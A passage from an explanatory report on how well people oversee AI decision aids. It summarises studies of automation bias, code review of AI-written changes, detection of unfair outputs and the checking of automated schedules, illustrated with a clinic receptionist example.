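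*AI Knows Best?* (2025) measures over-reliance on AI among tutors and online participants making decisions about tutoring. It counts every wrong answer as over-reliance if the AI's suggestion was also wrong. When participants saw only the AI's label, the rate was 66.0 per cent for tutors and 75.5 per cent for online participants. People who saw no AI suggestions also have an "over-reliance" rate under this definition, though a significantly lower one. The increase over that baseline is a better measure of harm than the full rate.

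The rate at which people catch wrong advice should be compared with the rate at which they reject right advice, since someone who rejected everything would catch every error. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode the AI in 30.5 per cent of trials, and the AI had been right in about two thirds of these. The study's figures imply that the AI was right in 75 per cent of all trials. If so, people rejected 39 per cent of its wrong advice and 28 per cent of its right advice, which gives a d′ of about 0.3, meaning that they could barely tell wrong advice from right. More detailed displays of the AI's advice made people agree with it more often but did not make them better at recognising when it was wrong.

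Specialists can do better. In the 2022 study *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions in 504 videos from real colonoscopies, with and without AI. They followed the AI's advice more when it was right than when it was wrong, and their diagnoses with AI were better than those that they or the AI made alone. They seem to have weighed their own certainty against the AI's reliability in each case, which requires knowing a lot about the lesions.

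Incentives also make a difference. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. Without a reward for accuracy, people with AI answered correctly about a third as often as people without it, and were more confident. Paying them for accuracy led them to override the AI more, but they still rarely said "I don't know", which is often the most useful answer an operator can give when the evidence is poor.

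### More cancers found, but errors still missed

A Swedish screening trial (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, 2026) seems to contradict the experiments on wrong advice. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, the AI sorted mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and helped them find cancers.

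Screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups. The AI also reduced the amount radiologists had to read. It did more of the job than Dratsch's simulated tool, since it helped decide how much human attention each mammogram got.

The trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.41). These rates and the detection percentages imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. So, per 1,000 women, the AI group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers.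 Many of the extra cancers probably wouldn't have come to light within two years, so the rise from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent probably overstates how much AI reduced the number of missed cancers that soon became apparent. Finding the extra cancers early may still save lives.

The result is still good, but it could occur even if radiologists are poor at catching the AI's mistakes. Suppose 100 women have cancer, and the AI flags 80 of them and misses 20. These numbers and the others below are invented, with totals close to the trial's percentages.

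| Cancers found | Among the 80 the AI flags | Among the 20 the AI misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| Radiologists with AI | 76 | 4 | 80 |

With AI, the radiologists find six more cancers overall, but they find only 4 of the 20 that the AI misses, compared with 10 without it. Twelve women benefit from the AI, while six would have been better off if their radiologist had worked alone. If the radiologists could use the AI's flags and still search the other images as carefully as before, they would find 86 cancers.

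A less accurate AI would turn the gain into a loss. If it flagged only 60 of the 100 cancers and the radiologists responded in the same way, they would find 65 with AI and 68 without. In this example, the AI helps only if it flags more than two thirds of the cancers.

As in Skitka's flight simulation, better overall results don't show how often people correct the machine. A hospital that relied on radiologists to catch the AI's mistakes, for example after a software update had made it worse, would need to measure separately how often they do.

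### People with AI compared with AI alone

People who can tell right AI advice from wrong should do better with AI than either they or the AI would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, tested this in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effect sizes as Hedges' g, in standard deviations.

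People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two (g = −0.54), but did better than both when the person was better (g = 0.46).

Cabrera and colleagues studied three tasks with the same interface and equally accurate AI. In two of them, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI's predictions, still below the AI alone. At classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI's answer. If so, human oversight would work worst where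 the AI is most clearly better than the person checking it.

However, people working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone even if they catch many of its errors. In the 100 cases based on *Beyond AI advice*, the AI alone got 77 right. People corrected ten of its errors but wrongly rejected 14 of its correct answers, which left 73 right. Whether their involvement is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does, as it did in the clinic. If each error people caught would have done twice as much harm as each one they introduced, they would reduce the total harm despite getting fewer cases right.

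Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since built a version of the meta-analysis that AI agents update automatically. It covers only generative AI, and almost none of its 420 papers were in the earlier analysis. As in that analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues checked small samples of the agents' work by hand and note that the agents may have missed studies or misread statistics.

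Both comparisons with the better of the two are rather demanding, because the better one is chosen after each experiment, when luck may have improved its result. The experiments may also have given people little chance to improve. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that most of the studies neglected ways to help people learn, such as telling them whether their decisions had been right. Without such feedback, people can hardly learn which kinds of advice to distrust.

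### Reviewing code that AI has written

Each piece of advice discussed so far has been a short answer to one question. Increasingly, AI produces the finished work and a person approves it, like the receptionist who is given a complete draft schedule. Software companies offer good evidence on this because their systems record every proposed change, review and approval.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer roughly doubled within ten months, and by the end AI had written about 90 per cent of the changes.

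The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of changes, so each had to handle about twice as many. The company made up most of the difference with automated review:

| Share of changes, per cent | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89 | 68 |
| A human review with a written comment | 39 | 21 |
| An automated AI review | 19 | 84 |

People approved about half of all changes without comment throughout. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after the increase, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval doesn't prove that the reviewer skipped the code, but it seems likely that many reviewers had no extra time for careful reading and simply approved the rest.

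The decline also affected code that AI didn't write. Among changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, AI-written changes were about as likely as others to get a human review, and got slightly more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at a larger set of projects, with 54,000 to 162,000 changes a quarter, and did find that people reviewed AI-written changes less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Comments per line of code fell by about half for all kinds of changes.

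Even so, the share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly at the company that He and colleagues studied. The company's developers were also no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. He and colleagues reasonably read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If the new code had been breaking the product every day, people would have noticed and undone much more of it.

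The revert rate is much weaker evidence that reviewers caught the errors. A faulty change shows up as a revert only if it gets past review, someone notices the problem and traces it to that change, and they undo the change instead of patching it. In the invented example below, review gets much worse and the revert rate stays the same.

| Out of 1,000 changes | Careful review | Hurried review |
|---|---|---|
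| Faulty changes | 40 | 60 |
| Faults the reviewers catch | 20 | 12 |
| Faults that get into the product | 20 | 48 |
| Faults someone notices later | 10 | 12 |
| Changes someone reverts | 5 | 5 |

More than twice as many faults get into the product, but people notice a smaller share of them, perhaps because fewer people now know the code well. They also patch more of the faults they find. If they stopped looking for problems, the revert rate would fall to zero.

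He and colleagues acknowledge that counting reverts and quick fixes misses defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code. They also found that changes labelled as AI-written were about six percentage points less likely to be reverts. This measures how often AI wrote the change that undid something, not how often someone had to undo AI's work, so it is weaker evidence about quality than it may seem.

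The company could estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by giving experts plenty of time to re-examine a random sample of approved changes, or by planting known faults and counting how many the reviewers find. The clinic would also undercount errors if it judged the receptionist's checking by how many bookings she later had to undo, because it would miss patients who got a bad slot and never complained.

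## Can people detect unfair or unethical outputs?

Faulty code sometimes breaks the product, which gives people another chance to find errors the reviewers missed, but an unfair output may never cause trouble that people trace back to it. For example, the clinic's double bookings can fall mostly on patients from the district with poor buses even when the tool's predictions are accurate.

People can recognise unfair decisions fairly well when someone has taught them the standard and they judge one decision at a time. It is much less clear whether they notice unfairness without being prompted, and knowing about it doesn't reliably change what they do. In one large experiment, professionals who knew an AI could discriminate followed it as often as others followed an AI they believed to be fair.

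### Why unfairness is harder to see

Langer and colleagues apply signal detection theory to unfairness as well as inaccuracy. They give examples of features of the task, the system and the person that could affect how well a receptionist recognises unfair outputs (her sensitivity) or how much evidence she needs before she reports one (her response criterion).

To score her answers, though, we need to know which outputs are unfair. Suppose the clinic makes 100 appointments for patients from the bus district and 100 for other patients. Thirty of the first group and 20 of the second miss their visits. The tool double-books 30 and 20 slots to match, but it can't predict which individuals will miss their visits, so within each group, patients who come are as likely to be double-booked as those who don't.

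| Standard of fairness | Bus district | Other patients | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups have the same share of slots double-booked | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | Unfair |
| Patients who turn up are equally likely to find someone else in their slot | 21 of 70 | 16 of 80 | Unfair |
| Double bookings match missed visits in each group | 30 for 30 | 20 for 20 | Fair |

Researchers call the first of these standards demographic parity. The clinic could meet it by double-booking 25 slots in each group, but one group would then have 25 double bookings for 30 missed visits, while the other would have 25 double bookings for 20 missed visits. As long as the groups miss visits at different rates, no schedule can meet every standard in the table. Two careful receptionists could therefore disagree about whether the same schedule is fair without either being wrong about the facts.

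Overseers can't judge outputs on accuracy alone, at least in the European Union. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that human oversight under Article 14 of the Act also covers the protection of fundamental rights.

People also get feedback about unfair outputs less often than about ordinary errors. If the tool wrongly predicts that Mr Adler will miss his appointment, he turns up and complains that someone has taken his slot. But a patient from the bus district who waits forty minutes doesn't know that patients from elsewhere waited ten, so she and the receptionist may both blame a busy morning.

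The receptionist also sees patients one at a time, while the unfairness lies in a difference between groups. Suppose the tool double-books 30 per cent of district patients and 20 per cent of the others. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5 per cent risk of finding one that doesn't exist, she needs this many cases in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 − 0.20)² ≈ 290

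The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. The middle bracket measures how much the two rates vary by luck. If the tool double-booked 22 per cent of district patients instead of 30, she would need about 6,500 cases in each group.

Suppose the clinic sees 40 patients a day, four of them from the district. If the true rate of double bookings were 30 per cent, two or more of the four would have one on about 35 per cent of days. At 20 per cent, that would happen on about 18 per cent of days. She can therefore learn very little from one bad Thursday. Because the clinic sees so many other patients, she would need only about 180 from the district, but seeing that many would still take nine weeks.

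The calculation also gives an upper limit on the receptionist's sensitivity. A perfect bookkeeper with 290 cases per group would have a d′ of 2.80 (1.96 + 0.84). Because d′ grows with the square root of the number of cases, it would be only about 0.9 after 29 cases per group, and lower still for a receptionist who relies on memory.

For this reason, *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone monitors results over days or weeks. It gives group fairness as an example of something to monitor across many decisions. Software can also show the comparison on the operator's screen, as Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) did for mock parole decisions in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*.

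An operator can still detect unfairness from a single output if they see the reason for that output. If the tool gave "lives in the bus district" as the reason for a double booking, the receptionist could object on the first day.

### Noticing, judging and acting

For an unfair schedule to be changed, the receptionist first has to notice that district patients get more double bookings. She then has to judge that this is wrong rather than a sensible response to missed visits. Finally, she has to act, such as by editing the schedule or telling the practice manager.

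Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that effective overseers need access to the relevant information, enough power over the system, self-control and intentions that fit the role. A receptionist who has no authority to change the booking rules may recognise that an automated schedule is unfair and still approve it. Someone who counted only her overrides would wrongly conclude that she hadn't noticed the unfairness.

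Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, measured the first two steps in five online studies of gender discrimination in pay. Participants first learned a company's rule that employees deserved a raise if their three performance scores averaged more than 3.5. They practised until they had correctly predicted 18 of 20 consecutive decisions. They then reviewed 256 decisions by a panel of supervisors, all fairly close calls, and flagged those that might be biased. Each decision appeared with the employee's name and portrait.

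In the first study, the 247 participants had an average d′ of 1.66 and a criterion of 0.15, which corresponds to flagging about 75 per cent of the unjust decisions and about 16 per cent of the just ones. Participants could have done this well without considering gender, by checking whether each decision followed the rule. The researchers had supplied the standard of fairness, so the task was close to an ordinary accuracy check.

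Gender affected participants' criterion, or how much evidence they needed to flag a decision. They needed less when the decision fitted a familiar stereotype, in which a woman was refused a raise or a man was given one. They therefore caught more of the unjust decisions of that kind, but also flagged more of the just ones. A later study found no sign that a familiar stereotype improved sensitivity, the ability to tell unjust decisions from just ones.

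After reviewing the decisions, participants rated how often the panel had refused raises to women and men who deserved them, from 0 (never) to 6 (always). These ratings measured how well they had noticed the overall pattern.

| Panel's pattern | Deserving women refused | Average rating | Deserving men refused | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against women | 32 of 64 | 3.54 | 0 of 64 | 2.31 |
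| Against men | 0 of 64 | 2.71 | 32 of 64 | 3.14 |
| No gender difference | 24 of 64 | 3.29 | 24 of 64 | 2.94 |

When there was a disparity, participants correctly identified its direction but greatly underestimated its size. They thought the panel had sometimes done things it had never done, and they rated it as harder on women even when it treated men and women alike. They gave these answers after 256 decisions in under an hour. They had been told to look for bias, and the disparity was far larger than the clinic's.

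In another of the studies, the researchers replaced pay raises with placement decisions, for which there was no familiar stereotype about who loses out. The pattern in the decisions no longer affected participants' judgements. Unfair scheduling at the clinic could therefore go unnoticed, because few receptionists will already suspect that the software disadvantages patients who live where the bus service is poor.

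Jakob and colleagues also had 243 people make the pay decisions themselves. These people tended to grant raises when in doubt, which may explain why reviewers were quicker to flag refusals. But they didn't favour either gender, so the stereotype seems to influence people later, when they ask why an unjust decision happened. The researchers acknowledge that this inference assumes people apply the pay rule the same way when deciding and reviewing. All the participants were White, so the results may not hold for other groups.

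### When professionals know about the bias

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when people don't have to discover the bias themselves. The researchers, mostly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

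The applicants were real people who, in an earlier session, had added up as many sums as they could in five minutes and decided how much to repay someone who had lent them money. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

One group of 460 professionals chose without AI. Another 474 saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the researchers told them that relying on it would not lead them to discriminate. The remaining 477 saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

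The professionals followed both AIs to the same small extent. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

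Yet the advice changed who the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI, they no longer did, and with the generic AI, they put women at a disadvantage. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians.

These results are compatible, because a small influence adds up if it is always in the same direction. Suppose professionals choose 1,000 times between a man and an equally good woman, and on their own they pick the woman 520 times. If an AI that favours men shifts their choices by five percentage points, they pick the woman 470 times. They still go against the AI in 47 per cent of cases, but they now choose men more often than women.

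"Algorithm aversion" may also be too strong a term for this result. The experiment had no group with a human adviser, so it can't show that people would have followed the same advice more readily from a person. Participants may just have found the grades unconvincing. In follow-up interviews, they doubted that an AI could rate a job interview.

The overrides were also not necessarily corrections. People who had said beforehand that they preferred a certain type of applicant chose more applicants of that type, whether they had advice from either AI or no AI at all. A professional who rejects a fair AI's advice to hire an Italian applicant may be acting on their own bias.

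The interviews suggest that some professionals would have trouble with the last step, acting on a problem. They saw themselves as representing their employer, put the company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Only 13 people were interviewed, all volunteers, but the experiment gave all its participants a similar incentive by paying them for picking strong performers and not for being fair.

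### When nobody mentions bias

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found that people followed biased advice far more closely. Their 528 participants, recruited online in the United States, had four minutes to read five résumés for a job and pick three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally well qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, which helped the researchers spot participants who weren't paying attention.

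Each participant did this four times, the first time without AI. In the other rounds, a simulated AI recommended candidates with no racial bias, with a moderate bias based on tests of real language models, or with a severe bias. In the severe rounds, it recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The researchers did not tell participants that the AI might be biased, only that they wanted to compare its recommendations with people's choices and see whether it saved time.

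Without AI, participants were about equally likely to choose mostly White or mostly non-White candidates for high-status jobs. When the AI's advice was severely biased, they were about 90 per cent likely to choose mostly candidates from the favoured group, whichever group that was. For low-status jobs, the figure was about 85 per cent.

Leaving aside the unsuitable candidate, everyone had to choose three people from two groups of two, so one group always got more places than the other. The 90 per cent figure therefore does not mean that people accepted nine out of ten recommendations. If 90 per cent of participants picked two from the favoured group and one from the other, and the rest did the reverse, each favoured candidate had a 95 per cent chance of an interview and each of the others had a 55 per cent chance. This is still a very large gap between equally qualified people.

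With moderate bias, the rate at which participants favoured each group did not differ significantly from the AI's. With severe bias it did, but this doesn't show that people noticed the bias. If an AI always favours the same group, every choice that departs from the AI's moves the participants' average away from its rate. With moderate bias, departures in opposite directions can cancel out.

Even people who called the AI's recommendations unimportant changed their choices by 49.3 per cent on average when severe bias went against common racial stereotypes, compared with 4 per cent when it matched them. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that employers shouldn't rely on staff to report how much an AI influences them.

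Some participants took an implicit-association test before reading the résumés. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures, on the theory that they respond faster to pairings they already associate, such as a racial group and high status. Taking the test first seemed to make participants select candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for a job about 13 per cent more often. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons were. The pattern also concerned the status of the job, not the AI's advice, so it doesn't show that the test helped people resist a biased AI.

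### Why the two results differ

We can put the two studies on the same scale by assuming that each person either follows the AI or tosses a coin. A rate of 90 per cent would then mean that 80 per cent of people followed the AI, and a rate of 55 per cent would mean that 10 per cent did. The difference is too large to be explained by how the researchers counted.

| Design | Gaudeul and colleagues | Wilson and colleagues |
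|---|---|---|
| Participants | Human resources and banking professionals | People recruited online |
| Told of possible bias | Yes, if using the generic AI | No |
| Candidates | Differed in age, education, income and interview score | About equally qualified |
| Task | Choose one of two | Choose three of five in four minutes |
| Advice | Grades for each characteristic and overall | Recommended or not |
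| Pay | Depended on the chosen applicant's performance | Fixed |

The warning can't be the main reason people followed the AI so little, because users of the fair AI in the European experiment were told it would keep them from discriminating, and they followed it just as little. Warnings can still have some effect. Experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* suggest that a warning can reduce how much people take on an AI's bias, at least among non-experts doing a simulated medical task.

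The candidates probably matter more. Wilson's participants had to choose between people with nearly equal qualifications, so even a slight nudge could decide their choice, and they lost nothing by following the AI. The professionals could consider other differences between applicants and had a financial reason to do so. This is a guess, since the studies differ in so many ways.

Neither experiment measured detection directly. Gaudeul and colleagues told people about the bias, and Wilson and colleagues gave each person at most two rounds of biased advice, far too few to establish a pattern. Both experiments show that letting a person make the final choice doesn't remove an AI's bias from the outcome.

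### Fairer results without detecting unfairness

There is also evidence that people can make an algorithm's results fairer. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 4,681 cases at a child protection agency in the United States. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years.

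Access to the risk-scoring tool reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21 per cent, although the teams investigated no more families overall. Teams without the tool investigated Black children with low risk scores more often than other children with low scores. Teams with the tool investigated both groups at similar rates, so the tool seems to have corrected a bias in people's decisions.

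The evidence that people also corrected the algorithm is less direct. Legal and practical obstacles ruled out a trial group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what it would have decided. They conclude that workers with the tool probably did better than the algorithm would have alone, at protecting children and at treating groups equally. In particular, the workers seem to have prevented excessive investigation of Hispanic and low-income families.

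Gaps in harm between groups of children also roughly halved when workers had the tool, but these changes were not statistically significant. Black children made up only 4 per cent of the sample, or about 190 cases split between the two arms. Only large differences can be detected in groups this small, as the clinic's calculation suggests.

The social workers had several advantages over Wilson's participants. They had information that the algorithm lacked, including the details of the latest allegation, and they discussed each family as a team. The tool gave them a score but they made the decision, so they still had to think about the case. Their notes suggest that the score drew their attention to family circumstances that it didn't include. They may have reached fairer decisions by understanding each family better, without asking whether the score was unfair.

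Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 candidate searches by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each job, an AI recommended 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could use the list and then search for more people, or skip it and do the whole search themselves.

For each list of candidates, Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women who were included by the share of available men who were included. A ratio of 1 means parity, and a lower ratio means that women were less likely than men to be included.

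| Candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations, all jobs | 0.699 |
| Everyone contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Everyone contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.854 |
| Of these, people chosen from the list | 0.791 |
| Of these, people found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

Recruiters who used the list came closest to parity, which Kaya and Bogers take as a sign that people and AI are fairer together than either is alone. In the article's text, these recruiters are 0.063 closer to parity than recruiters who didn't use the list, but the averages imply a difference of 0.041.

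The evidence only partly supports that conclusion, because recruiters chose when to use the list, and the jobs for which they used it may already have been different. On those jobs, the AI's own top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710, which implies roughly 0.68 on the jobs where recruiters skipped the list. This difference could account for much of the 0.041.

The comparison within the same jobs is stronger. The AI's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710, compared with 0.791 for the people recruiters chose from its list. Yet the recruiters could hardly have noticed and corrected a gender gap, because Jobindex had hidden candidates' names, photos and gender, although they may have guessed gender from other details in the CVs. A simpler explanation is that they chose the people who seemed best suited to each job, while the AI had learned from earlier decisions made when recruiters could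 still see names and photos.

Parity with the whole database may not be the right standard, since women and men don't apply for the same jobs in equal numbers. At a ratio of 0.854, women are still less likely than men to hear from a recruiter. A company couldn't rely on its recruiters to notice this, because it would have hidden the information they needed.

### Moral advice and distance from the consequences

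Some AI systems advise people directly on what is right. In *Zombies in the Loop?* (2022), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl gave people advice from an algorithm on an ethical dilemma. People trusted the advice even when they knew nothing about the algorithm's training data or had learned things about it that should have made them suspicious. In a 2023 experiment, the same researchers found that moral advice from ChatGPT swayed people who knew it came from a chatbot. ChatGPT's advice was inconsistent from one occasion to the next, and people underestimated how much it had influenced them.

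Bad moral advice may be harder to catch than a bad diagnosis because the operator has no measurement to check it against. But a person who changes her mind after hearing an argument hasn't necessarily made a mistake. These experiments are most worrying where people followed advice they had good reason to distrust, or didn't realise the advice had affected them.

Automation may also weaken people's sense that the decision is theirs. In a 2006 paper on the design of decision-support systems, the engineer Mary Cummings argued that an interface can create a "moral buffer", a psychological distance that lets people feel less responsible for harm they help to cause. Cummings was mainly concerned with military systems, but a clinic could have a mild version of this. A receptionist who approves two hundred bookings with a click doesn't hear patients' reactions, as she would if she phoned them to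 move their appointments.

The moral buffer is an argument, not an experimental result. In Skitka's flight simulation, people who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions. This offers the argument some indirect support, but the instructions were inaccurate rather than unethical.

### Does more automation make it worse?

None of the experiments on unfairness described here varied the degree of automation and measured how well people detected ethical problems, so any claim that more automation makes these problems harder to detect is an inference from other evidence.

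The inference is plausible because a receptionist who draws up the schedule herself has to decide whom to inconvenience, and she may feel uneasy when the same few streets keep coming up. If she only approves a finished schedule, she can miss the pattern. The moral buffer would also make her less inclined to act on any doubts.

There are reasons to be cautious, though. In the Berlin experiments, people with more automated aids were no worse at catching a wrong diagnosis than people with less automated ones. Benk and Miller found that AI recommendations can change how much evidence people require, but their participants were looking for themes in sets of words, not for injustice. A group difference that takes 290 cases per group to establish is also nearly invisible to someone working by hand. A more automated tool that kept complete records and compared the groups every month could even make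 the difference easier to see.

An experiment could test this by randomly assigning receptionists to one of the clinic's four versions of the tool and planting the same disparity in each version. The researchers would have to ask separately whether the receptionists had noticed the disparity, whether they thought it was wrong and what they had done about it. The researchers would also need a group working without the tool, because those receptionists might miss the disparity just as often.

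## What is different about checking a schedule?

Most of the outputs discussed so far are single answers, such as a diagnosis or a hiring recommendation, which a person can accept or reject. A schedule combines many answers that depend on each other. A receptionist can check every booking, find nothing wrong and still approve a bad schedule, because the problem may lie in how the bookings fit together or in the goal the software was set.

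Staff rosters, appointment books and multi-vehicle missions all have this structure, and software can take over the same four stages in each. The roster column below draws partly on *Regulating Algorithmic Management* (Lynn, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed the websites of 38 scheduling products. The mission column is based on a drone simulator that comes up again later.

| Stage | Staff roster | Appointment book | Mission for several drones |
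|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collects sales records and staff availability | Finds missed visits and unanswered reminders | Shows positions, threats and deadlines |
| Analysing it | Forecasts how many staff each hour needs | Scores each patient's risk of not coming | Predicts arrival times and busy periods |
| Selecting an action | Proposes who works when | Proposes who shares a slot | Recommends moving a deadline |
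| Carrying it out | Publishes the roster | Publishes the schedule and texts patients | Arms and fires unless the operator objects |

### Fixing one thing can break another

Suppose a café worker due at 7 a.m. calls in sick. The manager gives the shift to Ana, who finished at 11 the night before, leaving her only eight hours between shifts. Several American cities and one state have Fair Workweek laws, which, as Lynn and colleagues explain, require 9 to 11 hours of rest between shifts on consecutive days. They also require extra pay when an employer changes a schedule at short notice. To avoid the short rest, the manager tries Ben instead, but he is the only person on the afternoon shift who knows how to close the till, so the afternoon now needs someone else.

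Software can catch many problems like these, because the rules are explicit and it has the records. Of the 38 products, 32 advertised features such as alerts to help employers comply with labour law, although the websites did not disclose how these features work. An alert can warn the manager that Ana's new shift is illegal, but she still has to judge whether a legal roster is a good one.

The reviewer has little hope of finding the best schedule herself. Even ten patients can fill ten appointment slots in 3,628,800 different orders, and looking at each for one second would take 42 days without a break. *Distributed Cooperative Problem Solving in the Air Traffic Management System* (Smith, McCoy and Orasanu, 2001) describes this as a common tension in the design of complex systems, where people want the best overall solution but finding it is too complicated. Without knowing the best schedule,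 she can't tell how far a draft falls short of it. She will probably compare the draft with last week's, or with what she would have drawn up.

The rate of errors also depends on whether we count bookings or whole schedules. Suppose the clinic makes 40 bookings a day and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of being faulty. About 55 per cent of the daily draft schedules will then contain at least one fault. If the receptionist wrongly doubts 10 per cent of the sound bookings and rejects every draft schedule that contains a booking she doubts, she will reject nearly all of them.

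In practice, she can't do that, so she approves drafts she has doubts about. Her approval could mean that she noticed nothing, or noticed three odd bookings and thought moving them would make things worse. A clinic that logs only whether she approved the schedule can't tell which happened.

### When the machine plans first

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested how a computer's proposals affect people who are making a plan. They asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather, with ten pilots using each of three systems:

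- With the sketching system, pilots drew their own routes, and the computer worked out the fuel, timing and best altitudes.
- The second system could also find a route on request, once the pilot had set limits on turbulence and rain.
- The automatic system did all of this and also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem.

In the first of four cases, the computer's route passed north of a line of thunderstorms. With each of the more automated systems, nine of the ten pilots chose that route, compared with two of the ten who could only sketch. Most of the pilots who could only sketch also went north, but stayed farther from the storms in case the forecast was wrong.

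The researchers traced this difference to what the pilots had looked at. A pilot drawing a route had to choose each leg, which meant zooming in on a junction near the storm and seeing how close to the storm the next leg would pass. Pilots who received a complete route usually looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine. The receptionist's work changes in a similar way when she stops placing patients one at a time and starts approving a whole day's schedule at once.

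All the northern routes were reasonable, so the computer's influence did no harm in this case. The third case was designed to be harder. The software treated the weather forecast as certain, and the automatic system proposed an eastern route between two severe storms that could grow and merge. One sketcher, three pilots with the on-request system and four with the automatic one chose this poor route. The routine-failure trade-off predicts this pattern, but the numbers are small. Layton and colleagues report no significance test, and an exact test comparing one in ten sketchers with four in ten pilots using the automatic system gives a p value of about 0.30.

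Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic system worked out routes in more than one direction, more than in either of the other groups, so most of them were not simply accepting the first route they saw. Several drew a western route but rejected it only because the forecast showed moderate turbulence near the end. They then went back to the computer's poor eastern route without thinking through what would happen if the storms moved. One said afterwards that he would prefer the western route to the one he had just chosen.

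The pilots compared the two plans unevenly, rejecting their own over a single flaw and accepting the computer's by default. This differs from complacency in the sense of checking too little. A receptionist could make the same uneven comparison by trying one alternative to a draft schedule, finding that it leaves the doctor idle at noon, and approving the draft without looking for its flaws.

Planning by hand also produced poor routes. In the second case, four of the ten sketchers flew south into headwinds, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took eight minutes longer than going north. Three of the sketchers had never looked at the winds. In the third case, one sketcher went so far around the storms that he used 24 per cent more fuel than on the better western route, and the sketcher who chose the dangerous eastern route had found it without the computer's help.

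In the final case, the pilots disagreed about what a good plan was. Seventeen went north of a storm to save three minutes and about 2 per cent of the fuel, ten went south for a larger safety margin, and three kept to the original route. A researcher would have had to decide which plan was faulty before counting how many pilots caught it.

### Solving tomorrow's problem too early

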